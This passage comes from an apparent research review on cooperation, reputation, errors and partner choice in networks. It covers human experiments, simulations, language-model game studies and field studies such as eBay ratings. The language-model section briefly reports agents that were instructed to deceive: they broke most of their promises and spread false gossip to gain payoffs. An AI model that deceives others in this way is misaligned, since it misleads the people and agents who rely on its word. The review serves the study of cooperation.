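All four effects are statistically significant in the fast groups and none is in the slow groups. Gallo and colleagues infer that errors increase leniency and forgiveness only when links change quickly. But an effect can be significant in one condition and not in another even if it is equally large in both. The last column shows tests of the difference between fast and slow groups, calculated from the published estimates, and none of the four differences is significant. For inviting players with the worst records, the estimated effect is larger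 in the slow groups, though that estimate is very imprecise.

The slow groups provided less evidence. Players in them made 508 decisions about whether to drop a neighbour with a very poor record and 754 about neighbours with middling records, compared with 1,009 and 3,735 in the fast groups. The slow groups made 817 decisions about proposals, and the fast groups made 4,602.

*Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, reached a different conclusion about forgiveness. It found that errors made players significantly more willing to invite people with very poor records in the slow groups too (p = 0.030). The estimated effect was similar in both versions, but the earlier analysis accounted only for similarity among each person's decisions, while the published one accounts for similarity within a whole group. The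 published method is better because members of a group react to one another, and it roughly doubled the standard error.

Gallo and colleagues' explanation, that players lose less by being lenient when they can soon reconsider, is still plausible. The clearest support comes from comparing the two speeds directly. Without errors, the odds of dropping a neighbour with a very poor record at any one opportunity were 64% lower in the fast groups than in the slow groups. With errors, they were 75% lower. Both differences are statistically significant. Speed had no clear effect on forgiveness.

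Cooperators usually lost points through this leniency. A cooperator linked to a constant defector loses 5 points a round, or 3.5 on average when actions can be reversed. By the five-round calculation, someone with at most one cooperative act is very likely to be a constant defector. Many of these students, however, were neither constant defectors nor constant cooperators. Someone who means to cooperate half the time will show at most one cooperative act in five rounds about 19% of the time. A cooperator linked to such a person loses less, but still 0.7 points a round on average.

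Players' leniency also depended on how a link began. In the fast groups, players were quicker to drop a neighbour whose proposal they had accepted than one they themselves had wanted to link with. For neighbours with middling records, the odds of being dropped were about 50% higher if the player had only accepted the link. Links that both players had proposed lasted 6.8 rounds on average, compared with 5.6 for links that one had proposed and the other accepted.

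### Whether cooperators still found each other

If players keep and invite people with poor records, cooperators should be less likely to end up together. To test this, Gallo and colleagues classified players as early cooperators or early defectors by their first action, which they chose before seeing anyone else's behaviour. On average, 6.6 to 6.9 of the 12 players in a group were early cooperators. The label is rough, because in groups without errors the early defectors meant to cooperate in about half of later rounds.

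The researchers then calculated an index of assortment, which compares the share of an early cooperator's links that lead to other early cooperators with the share of early cooperators in the group. The index is 1 if early cooperators link only with each other and 0 if the two shares are equal. In the fast groups, it was 0.122 without errors and −0.006 with them (p = 0.046). In the slow groups, it was 0.061 without errors and −0.024 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

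Errors removed more than half of the assortment in the fast groups, but not all of it. Comparing the index with zero overstates the loss because players cannot link to themselves. If the 12 members of a group ignored type altogether, the index would be −1/11, or about −0.09. Against that benchmark, early cooperators linked with each other slightly more than expected by chance in all four conditions. In the fast groups without errors, 62.5% of their links were with other early cooperators, against the 53% expected by chance. With errors, 56% were, against an expected 52%.

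The index fell more in the fast groups (0.128) than in the slow ones (0.085), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Again, the results do not show that errors disrupt assortment only when links change quickly.

### Weaker retaliation

A player who cannot yet cut a link to a defector can still respond by defecting. Gallo and colleagues measured this action punishment by estimating how the chance that players who had meant to cooperate in the previous round would switch to defection depended on what their neighbours had just done. The next table shows how many times higher the odds of switching were when half of a player's neighbours had defected than when none had.

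| | No errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow groups | 10 | 4.8 |
| Fast groups | 6.2 | 2.7 |

Errors weakened this response at both speeds. They also made players more likely to defect when none of their neighbours appeared to have defected, with the odds of switching 2.7 times as high in the slow groups (p = 0.12) and 2.3 times as high in the fast groups (p < 0.05).

Both changes would occur if players simply allowed for errors. Suppose a player starts with no idea whether a neighbour meant to cooperate. An observed defection is then 85% likely to have been intended, and an observed cooperation is 15% likely to have been meant as a defection. The player should therefore believe that 15% of neighbours meant to defect when none appear to, and 85% when all appear to. If players respond to these beliefs exactly as players without errors respond to what they see, the figures in the right-hand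 column would be 5.1 and 3.6, and the odds of defecting when no neighbour appears to defect would rise by a factor of 2.0 in the slow groups and 1.7 in the fast ones. The estimates are all within one standard error of these predictions.

So players may have become less sure who the deliberate defectors were, rather than more tolerant of defection. Either way, a defector provokes less retaliation, which weakens deterrence.

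In the earlier version of the study, Gallo and colleagues wrote in the introduction that errors increase action punishment in the fast groups, but in the results section that errors reduce it. Each statement describes part of the pattern. In a fast group, errors make a player more likely to defect when fewer than about half of the player's neighbours have defected, and less likely when more than half have. The earlier version also reported that errors left retaliation unchanged in the slow groups, while the published article reports that they weakened it. The two estimates are almost identical (−1.46 and −1.53, with standard errors of 0.78 and 0.76), but only the second passes the conventional threshold for significance.

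### Cutting links instead of retaliating

The table also shows that players in fast groups retaliated less than players in slow groups. The difference is significant with errors (p < 0.05) and marginally significant without them (p < 0.10). Gallo and colleagues interpret this as players cutting links instead of retaliating, since players who can soon cut a link with a defector have less reason to defect on all their neighbours, including the cooperative ones.

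Players in fast groups were less likely to cut a link when they had the chance, but they had 5.5 times as many chances. The published estimates imply that, per round, they cut links with very poor partners at least twice as often as players in slow groups when there were no errors, and at least 1.4 times as often when there were errors.

The make-up of the networks supports this. The computer drew pairs at random, so the decisions about existing links are a representative sample of all links. In the slow groups, 26% of these decisions were about a neighbour who had cooperated at most one time in five, compared with 11% in the fast groups. Players in fast groups were more patient at each decision but still kept far fewer uncooperative neighbours.

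Gallo and colleagues therefore suggest that errors weaken retaliation in slow groups, where people mainly rely on it, and weaken both retaliation and partner choice in fast groups, where people rely more on choosing partners. The evidence that errors weaken retaliation is good at both speeds. The claim that they affect partner choice only in fast groups has much less support, because it rests on the comparisons between significant and insignificant results discussed above.

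The evidence that cutting links substitutes for retaliation comes from comparing different groups of people, so it does not show that any individual gave up retaliating because they could cut a link. Experimenters could test this directly by telling players, before they choose an action, which neighbours they will soon be able to drop.

### Defecting behind a good record

Errors might also tempt players with good records to cheat. Gallo and colleagues classed play as opportunistic when a player intended to defect even though at least four of their last five actions had been cooperative. Errors raised the rate of such play from 14% to 33% in the slow groups (p = 0.009) and from 16% to 30% in the fast groups (p = 0.021). The pace of change made little difference to the rate.

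However, the measure also counts retaliation as opportunism, such as when a player with a good record defects because several neighbours have just defected. Players in general also defected more when there were errors. The share of all choices that were meant as defections rose by about 16 percentage points in the slow groups and 12 in the fast ones, nearly as much as the 19 and 14 points among players with good records.

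Errors also change who has a good record. At any time, they spoil the records of about one in six constant cooperators, but a player who means to cooperate half the time still has a 19% chance of showing four or five cooperative acts, the same as without errors. With errors, players who mean to cooperate only some of the time therefore make up a larger share of those with good records. This adds to the apparent rise in opportunism, though the effect is probably too small to explain a doubling. Looking only at players whose neighbours had all cooperated would give a cleaner measure.

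### An experiment in which only the chance to change partners mattered

Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) also varied reputation and partner change together in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, but drew almost the opposite conclusion. In their study of 2,675 people, the chance to change partners drove the level of cooperation, while information about reputations influenced only whom people chose as partners. According to Northwestern University's summary, 1,979 of them, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, took part in the main experiment, which had 16 conditions.

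Each player began with about four neighbours and played for 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 50 units and gave the partner 100, so b/c was 2. In some networks the links never changed, while in others each player could cut a link, propose a new one and accept or reject others' proposals after every round. When choosing new partners, players saw either everyone's past behaviour, only that of people near them in the network, or nobody's. When people could change partners, nearly everyone was cooperating after two or three rounds, whatever information they had about potential partners.

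In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues dispute the conclusion of the new experiment, arguing that the experiment never tested cooperation without reputation. Even players without information about strangers knew what each of their current partners had done in the last round, both when choosing an action and when deciding which link to cut. A player who defected could therefore expect to lose partners. In the critics' own Madrid experiment, players who knew nothing about any individual's past actions cooperated less and less.

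This dispute is partly about the definition of reputation. Melamed and colleagues did remove reputation if it means news about people one has not yet dealt with, but not if it means anything that others know about a player's past, which includes a partner's last action. They showed that people can cooperate without knowing anything about strangers if they can observe their own partners accurately and leave them at once. This is close to Clark and colleagues' theoretical result that partner choice can work with poorer information than retaliation needs. Takács and colleagues' review reports the finding cautiously, saying that reputation "might not even be necessary".

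The experiment also could not have detected a large increase in cooperation from adding information about strangers, because almost everybody cooperated without it.

In a laboratory follow-up, the same team did find an effect of reputation. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, placed 334 students in 20 networks. Every student played in three settings, in which none, half or all of the links could change. Where change was possible, players could replace one partner after every three rounds. In half of the networks, they could see what percentage of the time each potential partner had cooperated. The table shows cooperation in the last three of 12 rounds.

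| Links that could change | No information about potential partners | Information about potential partners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 73% |
| Half | 86% | 90% |
| All | 92% | 98% |

Both factors had significant effects, but the chance to change links raised cooperation by 22 to 25 percentage points, while information raised it by only 3 to 6. Information did not make changeable links more or less valuable. Changeable links also raised cooperation between people whose own link was permanent, and information did not explain this, since it happened with and without information.

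A player's odds of cooperating with a partner were about 27 times higher if that partner had cooperated in the previous round than if the partner had defected. Players also cooperated more immediately after a partner dropped them, but this effect had disappeared by the following round. The experimenters did not choose whom partners dropped, so dropped players may have differed from others in ways that the analysis did not account for.

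### Why the two experiments disagree

Antonioni and colleagues warn that experiments on changing networks differ in how often players can update links, who must agree to them, what players know and, above all, the payoffs. Both experiments here require the two players to agree to a new link, but they differ in the other three respects.

| | Gallo and colleagues | Melamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
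| Source of doubt | Any action may have been reversed | Strangers' past may be unknown, but a partner's last action is always accurate |
| Pace of change compared | 9% or 50% of pairs drawn each round | No changes, or changes after every round |
| Who decides which links can change | The computer, at random | The players |
| b/c | 4, minus 3 points per link | 2 |
| Two linked defectors | Lose 3 points each | Earn nothing |
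| Neighbours at the start | 11 | About 4 |
| Rounds | At least 25 | 16 |
| Measure of cooperation | Cooperating pairs out of all possible pairs | Share of choices |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the kind of uncertainty. Melamed and colleagues left players with one accurate fact about each partner, which was enough to identify anyone who had just defected. Gallo and colleagues gave players five facts about everyone, each of which might be wrong. When a cooperative action was reversed, neighbours also lost its benefit. The results are therefore compatible, because people may manage well without information about strangers and still do badly when they cannot trust what they see their own partners do.

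The experiments also varied pace over different ranges. Melamed and colleagues compared some choice of partners with none, while Gallo and colleagues compared a little choice with a lot. A player in the Singapore experiment could drop a particular neighbour only when the computer drew that pair, while a player in the Mechanical Turk experiment could drop a neighbour after the next round. So even the fast groups in Singapore had less control over their partners, and they began with many more of them.

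Some of the remaining disagreement about reputation may come from differences in how the studies measured cooperation. In Gallo and Yan's experiment, information about strangers clearly raised the share of pairs who were linked and cooperating, but its effect on individual choices was less certain. People who know nothing about strangers form fewer links, which lowers the share of linked, cooperating pairs even if people are just as cooperative. Melamed and colleagues counted individual choices, so their measure would not reflect this drop.

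Melamed and colleagues also found that when players could choose a separate action for each partner, cooperation was as high in fixed networks as in changing ones. This supports the idea that cutting links and retaliating are substitutes, since players who can defect on one neighbour alone have less need to cut the link. But players in the follow-up experiment also chose separately for each partner, and they still cooperated 22 points more when all links could change than when none could.

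Who takes part may also matter. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* found that changeable links significantly raised cooperation among people who care about others' earnings, but the increase was mostly not significant among people who care mainly about their own. Here, too, the estimated effects in the two groups were not far apart (0.98 and 0.65 on the same scale in networks of similar people), so the experiment is only weak evidence that selfish people respond less.

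People outside the laboratory also consider more than past cooperation when they choose partners. The University of South Carolina's *The Social Structural Foundations of Reputation, Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior* (2019) describes an experiment in which the same team let players choose partners by social identity, by reputation or by both. Choosing partners with a shared identity raised cooperation beyond the effects of reputation and of being able to change partners. It also produced more tightly clustered networks. Shared identity might therefore help people find reliable partners when records are noisy, while making groups more segregated, but neither this experiment nor that of Melamed and colleagues included reversed actions. Gallo and colleagues had no groups with fixed links, so neither team measured how much the freedom to leave helps when players can't be sure what a partner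 meant to do.

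## Simulated players and language models

Laboratory groups are expensive, and many experiments on changing networks had too few of them to settle their research questions. Computer programs can play as many games as a researcher likes, but what researchers can learn from their play depends on where the programs' rules come from.

### Cheaters in a group of 500

Lozano and colleagues took their rules from people. They simulated the Lausanne experiment in which players could pay for a better record, using the same payoffs and the same cooperation index, which runs from 0 to 5. Their agents act by chance, with probabilities that depend on these indices:

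- An agent divides its neighbours' average index by five and multiplies the result by 0.95. This is the probability that it cooperates, so neighbours with an average index of 3 make it cooperate 57% of the time.
- Each agent may cut the link to its worst neighbour. If the average index is 3 and the worst neighbour shows 1, it cuts the link two thirds of the time.
- Each agent can also propose a link to a random stranger. The stranger always accepts a proposer whose index is above its own neighbours' average, and is less likely to accept the further the index falls below that.
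- Half of the agents are cheaters. A cheater defects outright with probability 0.3 and otherwise follows the first rule. It buys enough points each round to match its neighbours' average. The other agents do this only a quarter of the time.

Lozano and colleagues took the share of cheaters and the honest agents' purchases from the experiment and chose the remaining values that best matched it. With 20 agents, displayed indices were about half a point higher than true ones. The researchers then simulated groups of 500 for 100 rounds, compared with groups of 20 for 30 rounds in the experiment. The pattern held and fluctuated less, and groups of 1,000 gave much the same result. Cheaters still cooperated less than the others while showing an index of about 3.

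Lozano and colleagues point out that their model's match with the experiment is unsurprising, because they picked the parameters to produce it. They do not offer the model as an explanation of how people behaved, and they say it cannot be applied to other situations. They also doubt its prediction that agents will keep adding links. Agents do so because the model has no penalty for links, whereas people in most real networks average no more than 15 contacts.

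The agents also ignore how many points they earn, so they never tire of being cheated. The model therefore can't show whether fraud would do more harm if faking were cheaper or if cooperators lost points to defectors, a question the Lausanne experiment left open. Some of the model's results follow directly from its rules. If every record is genuine and an agent's neighbours are typical of the group, the factor of 0.95 alone makes cooperation shrink by about 1.7% a round, or about 40% over 30 rounds and 80% over 100.

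### Who gains from reputation

Fraud in Lausanne moved earnings from honest players to cheaters. Accurate records might do the reverse. Milena Tsvetkova examined this in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, using a simulation and data from earlier experiments. She measured inequality in earnings with the Gini coefficient and checked whether people who cooperated more earned more.

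Her 100 simulated agents are a mix of constant cooperators, constant defectors and agents who cooperate if enough of their partners do. In some runs, the computer builds a new random network every round. In others, each agent may replace one defecting partner per round, and new links need both agents' consent. When the computer picked partners, showing everyone's last action made earnings more equal, because a defector's next partners could retaliate. When agents picked partners, showing last actions could make earnings less equal if there were many constant defectors, who ended up isolated. In both cases, showing last actions almost always tied earnings more closely to cooperation.

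The experimental data fit the first prediction better than the second. Records lowered inequality in seven of eight comparisons where experimenters rematched people at random, but raised it in only ten of 23 where people chose their partners, about what chance would produce. The eight comparisons come from six experiments, some of which used the same control groups for several kinds of record, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.035 suggests.

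Among the experiments where people chose their partners, only the Madrid one showed a clear rise in inequality. Its players could exclude defectors only when they saw records. When people chose their partners, records also tended to bring earnings into line with cooperation, as they did in 12 of 15 comparisons. That count omits eight comparisons from the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, where nearly everyone cooperated and earnings hardly varied.

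### Programs that learn whom to choose

In both of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance how agents would respond to a good or bad record. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let agents learn how to respond. Their agents used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how many points each choice will eventually bring, usually takes the choice with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Payoffs followed the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a point for every game played. In each round, every agent saw the others' last actions and chose one of them as a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse.

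When the computer paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose, they went through several stages:

| Training episodes | What most agents had learned |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | To defect, since they could not yet tell good partners from bad |
| About 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick partners who had cooperated, and mostly to exploit them |
| About 5,000 to 15,000 | To retaliate against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators |
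| After about 15,000 | To play tit-for-tat, with most games ending in mutual cooperation |

Cooperators did well in the second stage only because others chose them so often. Retaliation then had to develop before cooperation became common, although it put the agents that retaliated at a disadvantage. An agent that had just punished a defector had a defection on its own record, so others were less likely to choose it. Because of this flaw in image scoring, unconditional cooperators had the highest payoffs for a while, since others punished defectors for them.

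The agents' random experiments work like implementation errors. The agents made a random move in 5% of games, which reversed their preferred action about 2.5% of the time. With more randomness, the group passed through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, it never reached cooperation, even after twice as much training. Some noise was necessary because an agent that never tried cooperating could not learn that cooperation was beneficial.

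These results show that selfish learners can learn to cooperate through partner choice, without a built-in preference for cooperation. They are little guide to how quickly people would do so, because people in a laboratory play a few dozen rounds and already know what reputation is. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) extends the approach to pairs that stay together for ten rounds, and combines partner choice with reputation and punishment.

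### Language models and accidental defections

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can play these games without being trained on them if a researcher describes the rules in words and asks for a choice. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had Gemma 3, a small Google model, play a prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed each action with 10% probability. Games lasted 30 rounds, though the agents did not know this. The researchers instructed some agents only to earn as much as they could, and others to be benevolent or to deceive.

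When they could not send messages, the agents with neutral instructions played most like "hard tit-for-tat", which defects if the partner has defected in any of the last three rounds. This rule works badly when there are errors. If each action is reversed 10% of the time, the first error comes after about five rounds on average, and from then on both players keep seeing recent defections and keep defecting. To start cooperating again, one of them would have to see three cooperative acts in a row that were all errors, a one-in-a-thousand chance. People are far more lenient. In the Harvard experiment, 57% to 60% of participants used lenient strategies when the error rate was 1/8 and b/c was at least 2.

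The comparison is less clear for forgiveness. After a round in which both players defected, the silent agents returned to cooperation 9% of the time. At Harvard, with a 1/8 error rate, 15% to 33% of people returned to cooperation after punishing a partner, but that measure includes easier cases, such as a partner who has already started cooperating again. Almost nobody there used win-stay, lose-shift, which resumes cooperation straight after mutual defection.

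Free messages raised the agents' rate of return to 22%. Neutral agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, so partners could treat an occasional defection as an accident. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of theirs. In a four-player game where a free rider profits from the whole group's effort, messages nearly doubled the earnings of a lone deceiver. The others could not withhold cooperation from the deceiver alone, a limit also faced by players in a network who must choose one action for all their neighbours.

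In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models to write complete strategies instead of choosing a move each round. The design comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which tested two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each newer model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then met in matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar put 12 agents in a population where higher earners gradually replaced the others until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won under the plainest instructions.

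| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 start aggressive, no errors | 4 of 12, 10% errors | 8 of 12 start aggressive, no errors | 8 of 12, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If all strategies earned the same | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

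Errors helped aggressive strategies for every model and every style of instruction. They move the results most of the way towards the bottom row, so cooperative strategies lose most of their advantage. This is probably because cooperative strategies start to punish one another's errors, and each player makes about 100 errors in a match of 1,000 rounds. Retaliation has less time to do damage in human games averaging eight rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies lost less to errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the difference could be due to chance.

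### Language models and strangers' records

Language models, like people, cooperate less when their partners keep changing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. Games continued with probability 0.8, and players could see the last three rounds. A score of 0 means the group earned what it would if everyone defected, and a score of 1 means it earned what it would if everyone cooperated.

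| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single meeting | 0.07 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with a record of that partner's recent games | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the recent games of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |

The extra detail in the last row did not help and may have done harm, although the gap between the last two scores is within the margin of error. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, by contrast, people gave most when they had the fuller record. The models also cooperated more with partners who had no record than with partners who had just cooperated, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time on partners who had just defected. Bolton and colleagues' participants gave to people who had just defected more often than the models did, even when giving was expensive.

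Longer records lowered cooperation among strangers as well. A higher chance of another round should have raised cooperation but lowered it. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied the visible history from none to 80 rounds in four dilemmas, also reports that longer recall erodes cooperative intent. Longer records did not lower cooperation among the people in Madrid.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results from gossip. Their agents played a donation game in which no two met twice. When nobody could tell others what had happened, six of the eight models never gave, one gave 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time. When each recipient posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, giving rose to between 60% and 100%. Models built for step-by-step reasoning gave only when a selfish player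 could gain from it. They mostly stopped giving when the game had a known last round, even with gossip.

Gossip remained useful despite some dishonesty. In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, but in most cases the honest agents still earned more. The honest agents checked the messages against their own experience, much as players did in the simulations by Schmid and colleagues. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 made cooperation drop sharply if the agents had not agreed on what the two signals meant.

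Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of Tewolde and colleagues, who used a continuation value of 0.8, let agents read three rounds of history, and mixed different models. Zhu and colleagues used a continuation value of 0.99, let agents read a running log, and built each community from copies of a single model. Such copies are likely to read a message in the same way, so the disagreements about reputation that Hilbe and colleagues found so damaging would seldom arise.

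### Language models that choose their partners

Researchers have done much less on partner choice among language models. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave eight agents 16 rounds of a game with the b/c of 2 that Rand and colleagues had used on changing networks. After each round, agents could keep or drop a neighbour and add a stranger, knowing only the other's last action. When all eight agents were copies of one model, the four models behaved very differently:

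| Model | Cooperation, depending on the starting network |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 86% to 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% to 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% to 43% |

Networks of cooperative models grew denser, while Gemma 3's networks lost links. But Fardnia and colleagues neither varied how often links could change nor included groups with fixed links, so the experiment cannot show whether partner choice raised cooperation. Cooperation depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, averaging 65% when they were neutral, 89% when they told agents to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when they told agents to maximise the whole society's wealth.

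*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) combines the two factors in a system where agents form opinions from direct encounters and gossip, then decide whom to stay connected to. Cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated those who exploited others. None of these studies both reverses actions at random and lets agents change partners, so the experiment by Gallo and colleagues has no counterpart among language models.

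### Do language models stand in for people?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) takes 20% to 50% as the usual range of human cooperation in prisoner's dilemma studies. Every model it tested cooperated either far more than that or not at all, and only three of twelve showed the usual decline over repeated rounds. A simple learning rule from 1995, which repeats choices that have earned high payoffs, cooperated 42% of the time. A model that never cooperates, whatever the conditions, is clearly a poor substitute for a person. Still, the range is a crude test, since people at Harvard cooperated in 32% to 82% of rounds depending on the payoffs and the error rate.

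Models can also match the average for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reruns a human network experiment with the payoffs used in Madrid, and finds that groups of agents reproduced the overall level of cooperation without choosing as individual people did. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents with personalities and an ability to reason about others failed to reproduce the extra cooperation that people showed when they could exclude group members as well as gossip about them. Once the researchers made the agents reflect on strategy too, contributions rose over time with exclusion and fell without it, as they had among people. A design adjusted to fit a known result still needs to be tested on results the researchers do not know.

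Language models also add their own noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares each model's play with the simple rule it most resembles. Departures from that rule ranged from 7% of rounds for Grok 4.20 and a large Qwen model to 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Dreber and colleagues estimated that people departed from their strategies in 9% to 12% of choices. The 2026 paper warns against reading too much into its figures, and some departures may be deliberate choices by models following a rule the paper did not include.

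The prisoner's dilemma is a particularly doubtful test because the text that models learn from often describes both the game and tit-for-tat. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in this game and suspect that familiarity may be one reason. Zúñiga Bolívar's results are consistent with this. When the instructions disguised the game as something like a trade negotiation, aggressive strategies won more often for all four models. With eight of the 12 agents aggressive at the start and no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 65% of the time, up from 24%. Translating the disguised strategies back into moves may explain some of that change.

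Findings about one generation of models also may not apply to the next. Tewolde and colleagues cite a study by Fontana and colleagues in which earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated game. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a donation game with three models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most and GPT-4o least. In Zúñiga Bolívar's newer comparison of four models, OpenAI's was the most cooperative.

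## Evidence from communities, markets and field experiments

Laboratory participants usually play for small sums against people they will never knowingly meet again. Researchers have looked for the same effects among neighbours, traders, foragers and borrowers, who have more at stake. Few of these field studies separate reputational uncertainty from the pace of social change, because the two often occur together. For example, a renter who moves every year is less well known to the neighbours and also has less to lose by disappointing them.

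### Signing up where the neighbours can see

*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with a California electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Volunteers let the company fit a device that turns down their air conditioning when demand peaks. Everyone on the grid benefits, while the volunteer bears the inconvenience. The researchers sent leaflets to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. On some sheets, residents signed up with their name and unit number, and on others only with a code that neighbours could not recognise.

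| Residents | Signed up with a code | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 in the main experiment | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Another 1,005, whose leaflets left out the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

The company had previously offered $25 for signing up, which raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. If the effect of money grows in proportion to the amount, the company would have needed to offer $174 to match the effect of names.

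Owners responded to visibility much more than renters did. The researchers expected this, because renters move more often and so invest less in relationships with their neighbours. Renters signed up more often than owners when they could do so anonymously, so the difference was not simply due to renters being unable to join. The experimenters could not assign people to rent or own, so other differences between the groups could explain the result, though it remained after adjusting for ethnicity, language, missed payments and past electricity use. Few renters signed up. If half of the 393 renters saw each kind of sheet, about nine signed up with a code and 12 by name. The statistical tests treat the 15 associations as the independent units, and tests with so few units tend to overstate certainty.

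The last row of the table offers weaker support for the reputation explanation than Yoeli and colleagues suggest. They expected visibility to matter less when residents did not see the scheme as a public good, and the gap between named and anonymous sign-up was smaller without the public-benefit wording (p = 0.098). But named sign-up was almost the same with and without that wording. The gap shrank because anonymous sign-up was twice as high without it, which the theory does not predict.

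Indirect reciprocity requires people to care about their own reputations and, as *Helping in humans and other animals* stresses, others to voluntarily reward those with good reputations. Yoeli and colleagues did not measure whether neighbours treated volunteers any better. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether people reward good reputations on a website where members do each other free services. They created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, then sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to help the profiles with a history of helping. They may have been rewarding past generosity or trusting an active member more than an unknown one.

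Visibility usually has a smaller effect than it did in California. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis, found a small positive effect overall that varied considerably with the situation. Yoeli and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which visible contributions raised cooperation among Americans but not among Romanian students, who did not punish bad behaviour.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

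Buyers on eBay normally pay before the seller ships, so they depend on the seller's record. Sellers with good records tend to get higher prices, but they may also have better goods, better photographs and quicker replies to questions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) controlled for these differences in *The value of reputation on eBay* by having one dealer sell under several names.

The dealer, John Swanson, was a co-author who sold vintage postcards. His score, the number of customers who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively, was above 2,000. He paired similar lots, and a random device decided which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new ones. In 198 pairs, he sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new names. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more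 for lots sold under the established name, or $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to nearly 20%.

Some of this premium may come from returning customers, who would have trusted Swanson even without a rating system. People who had reviewed him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his own lots and 11% of those on the new names' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

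In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and compared 35 further pairs of lots. The names with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots and the others 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When prices differed, the names with negative ratings got the higher price slightly more often. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which hardly differed between the names, and never opened the detailed ratings.

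Buyers may also have had little reason to care about a bad mark. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a complaint on 0.71% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier complaint. Complaints were about 3.5 times as likely for the second group, but the extra risk was only 1.8 percentage points. Even if every complaint meant that the buyer lost the whole price, that risk would reduce the value of a $15 lot by 27 cents, far too little to detect with 35 pairs.

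By the same reasoning, the 8.1% premium looks too large. Sellers with at least 500 positive ratings had no complaints in 658 sales, so their recorded risk was less than one percentage point lower than that of the small sellers with clean records. Sellers with no ratings may be riskier, buyers may be overcautious, or the records may understate how often sales went wrong.

### When an honest review is risky

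Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, found that eBay's rules discouraged complaints. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other and eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first. The researchers examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007:

- Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51% if not.
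- The two ratings agreed much more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35).
- Sellers who gave a negative rating in return typically did so within a day, while those who returned a positive one took about three days.
- When the buyer complained and the seller did not, the buyer had rated second more than 70% of the time, when it was too late for the seller to retaliate.

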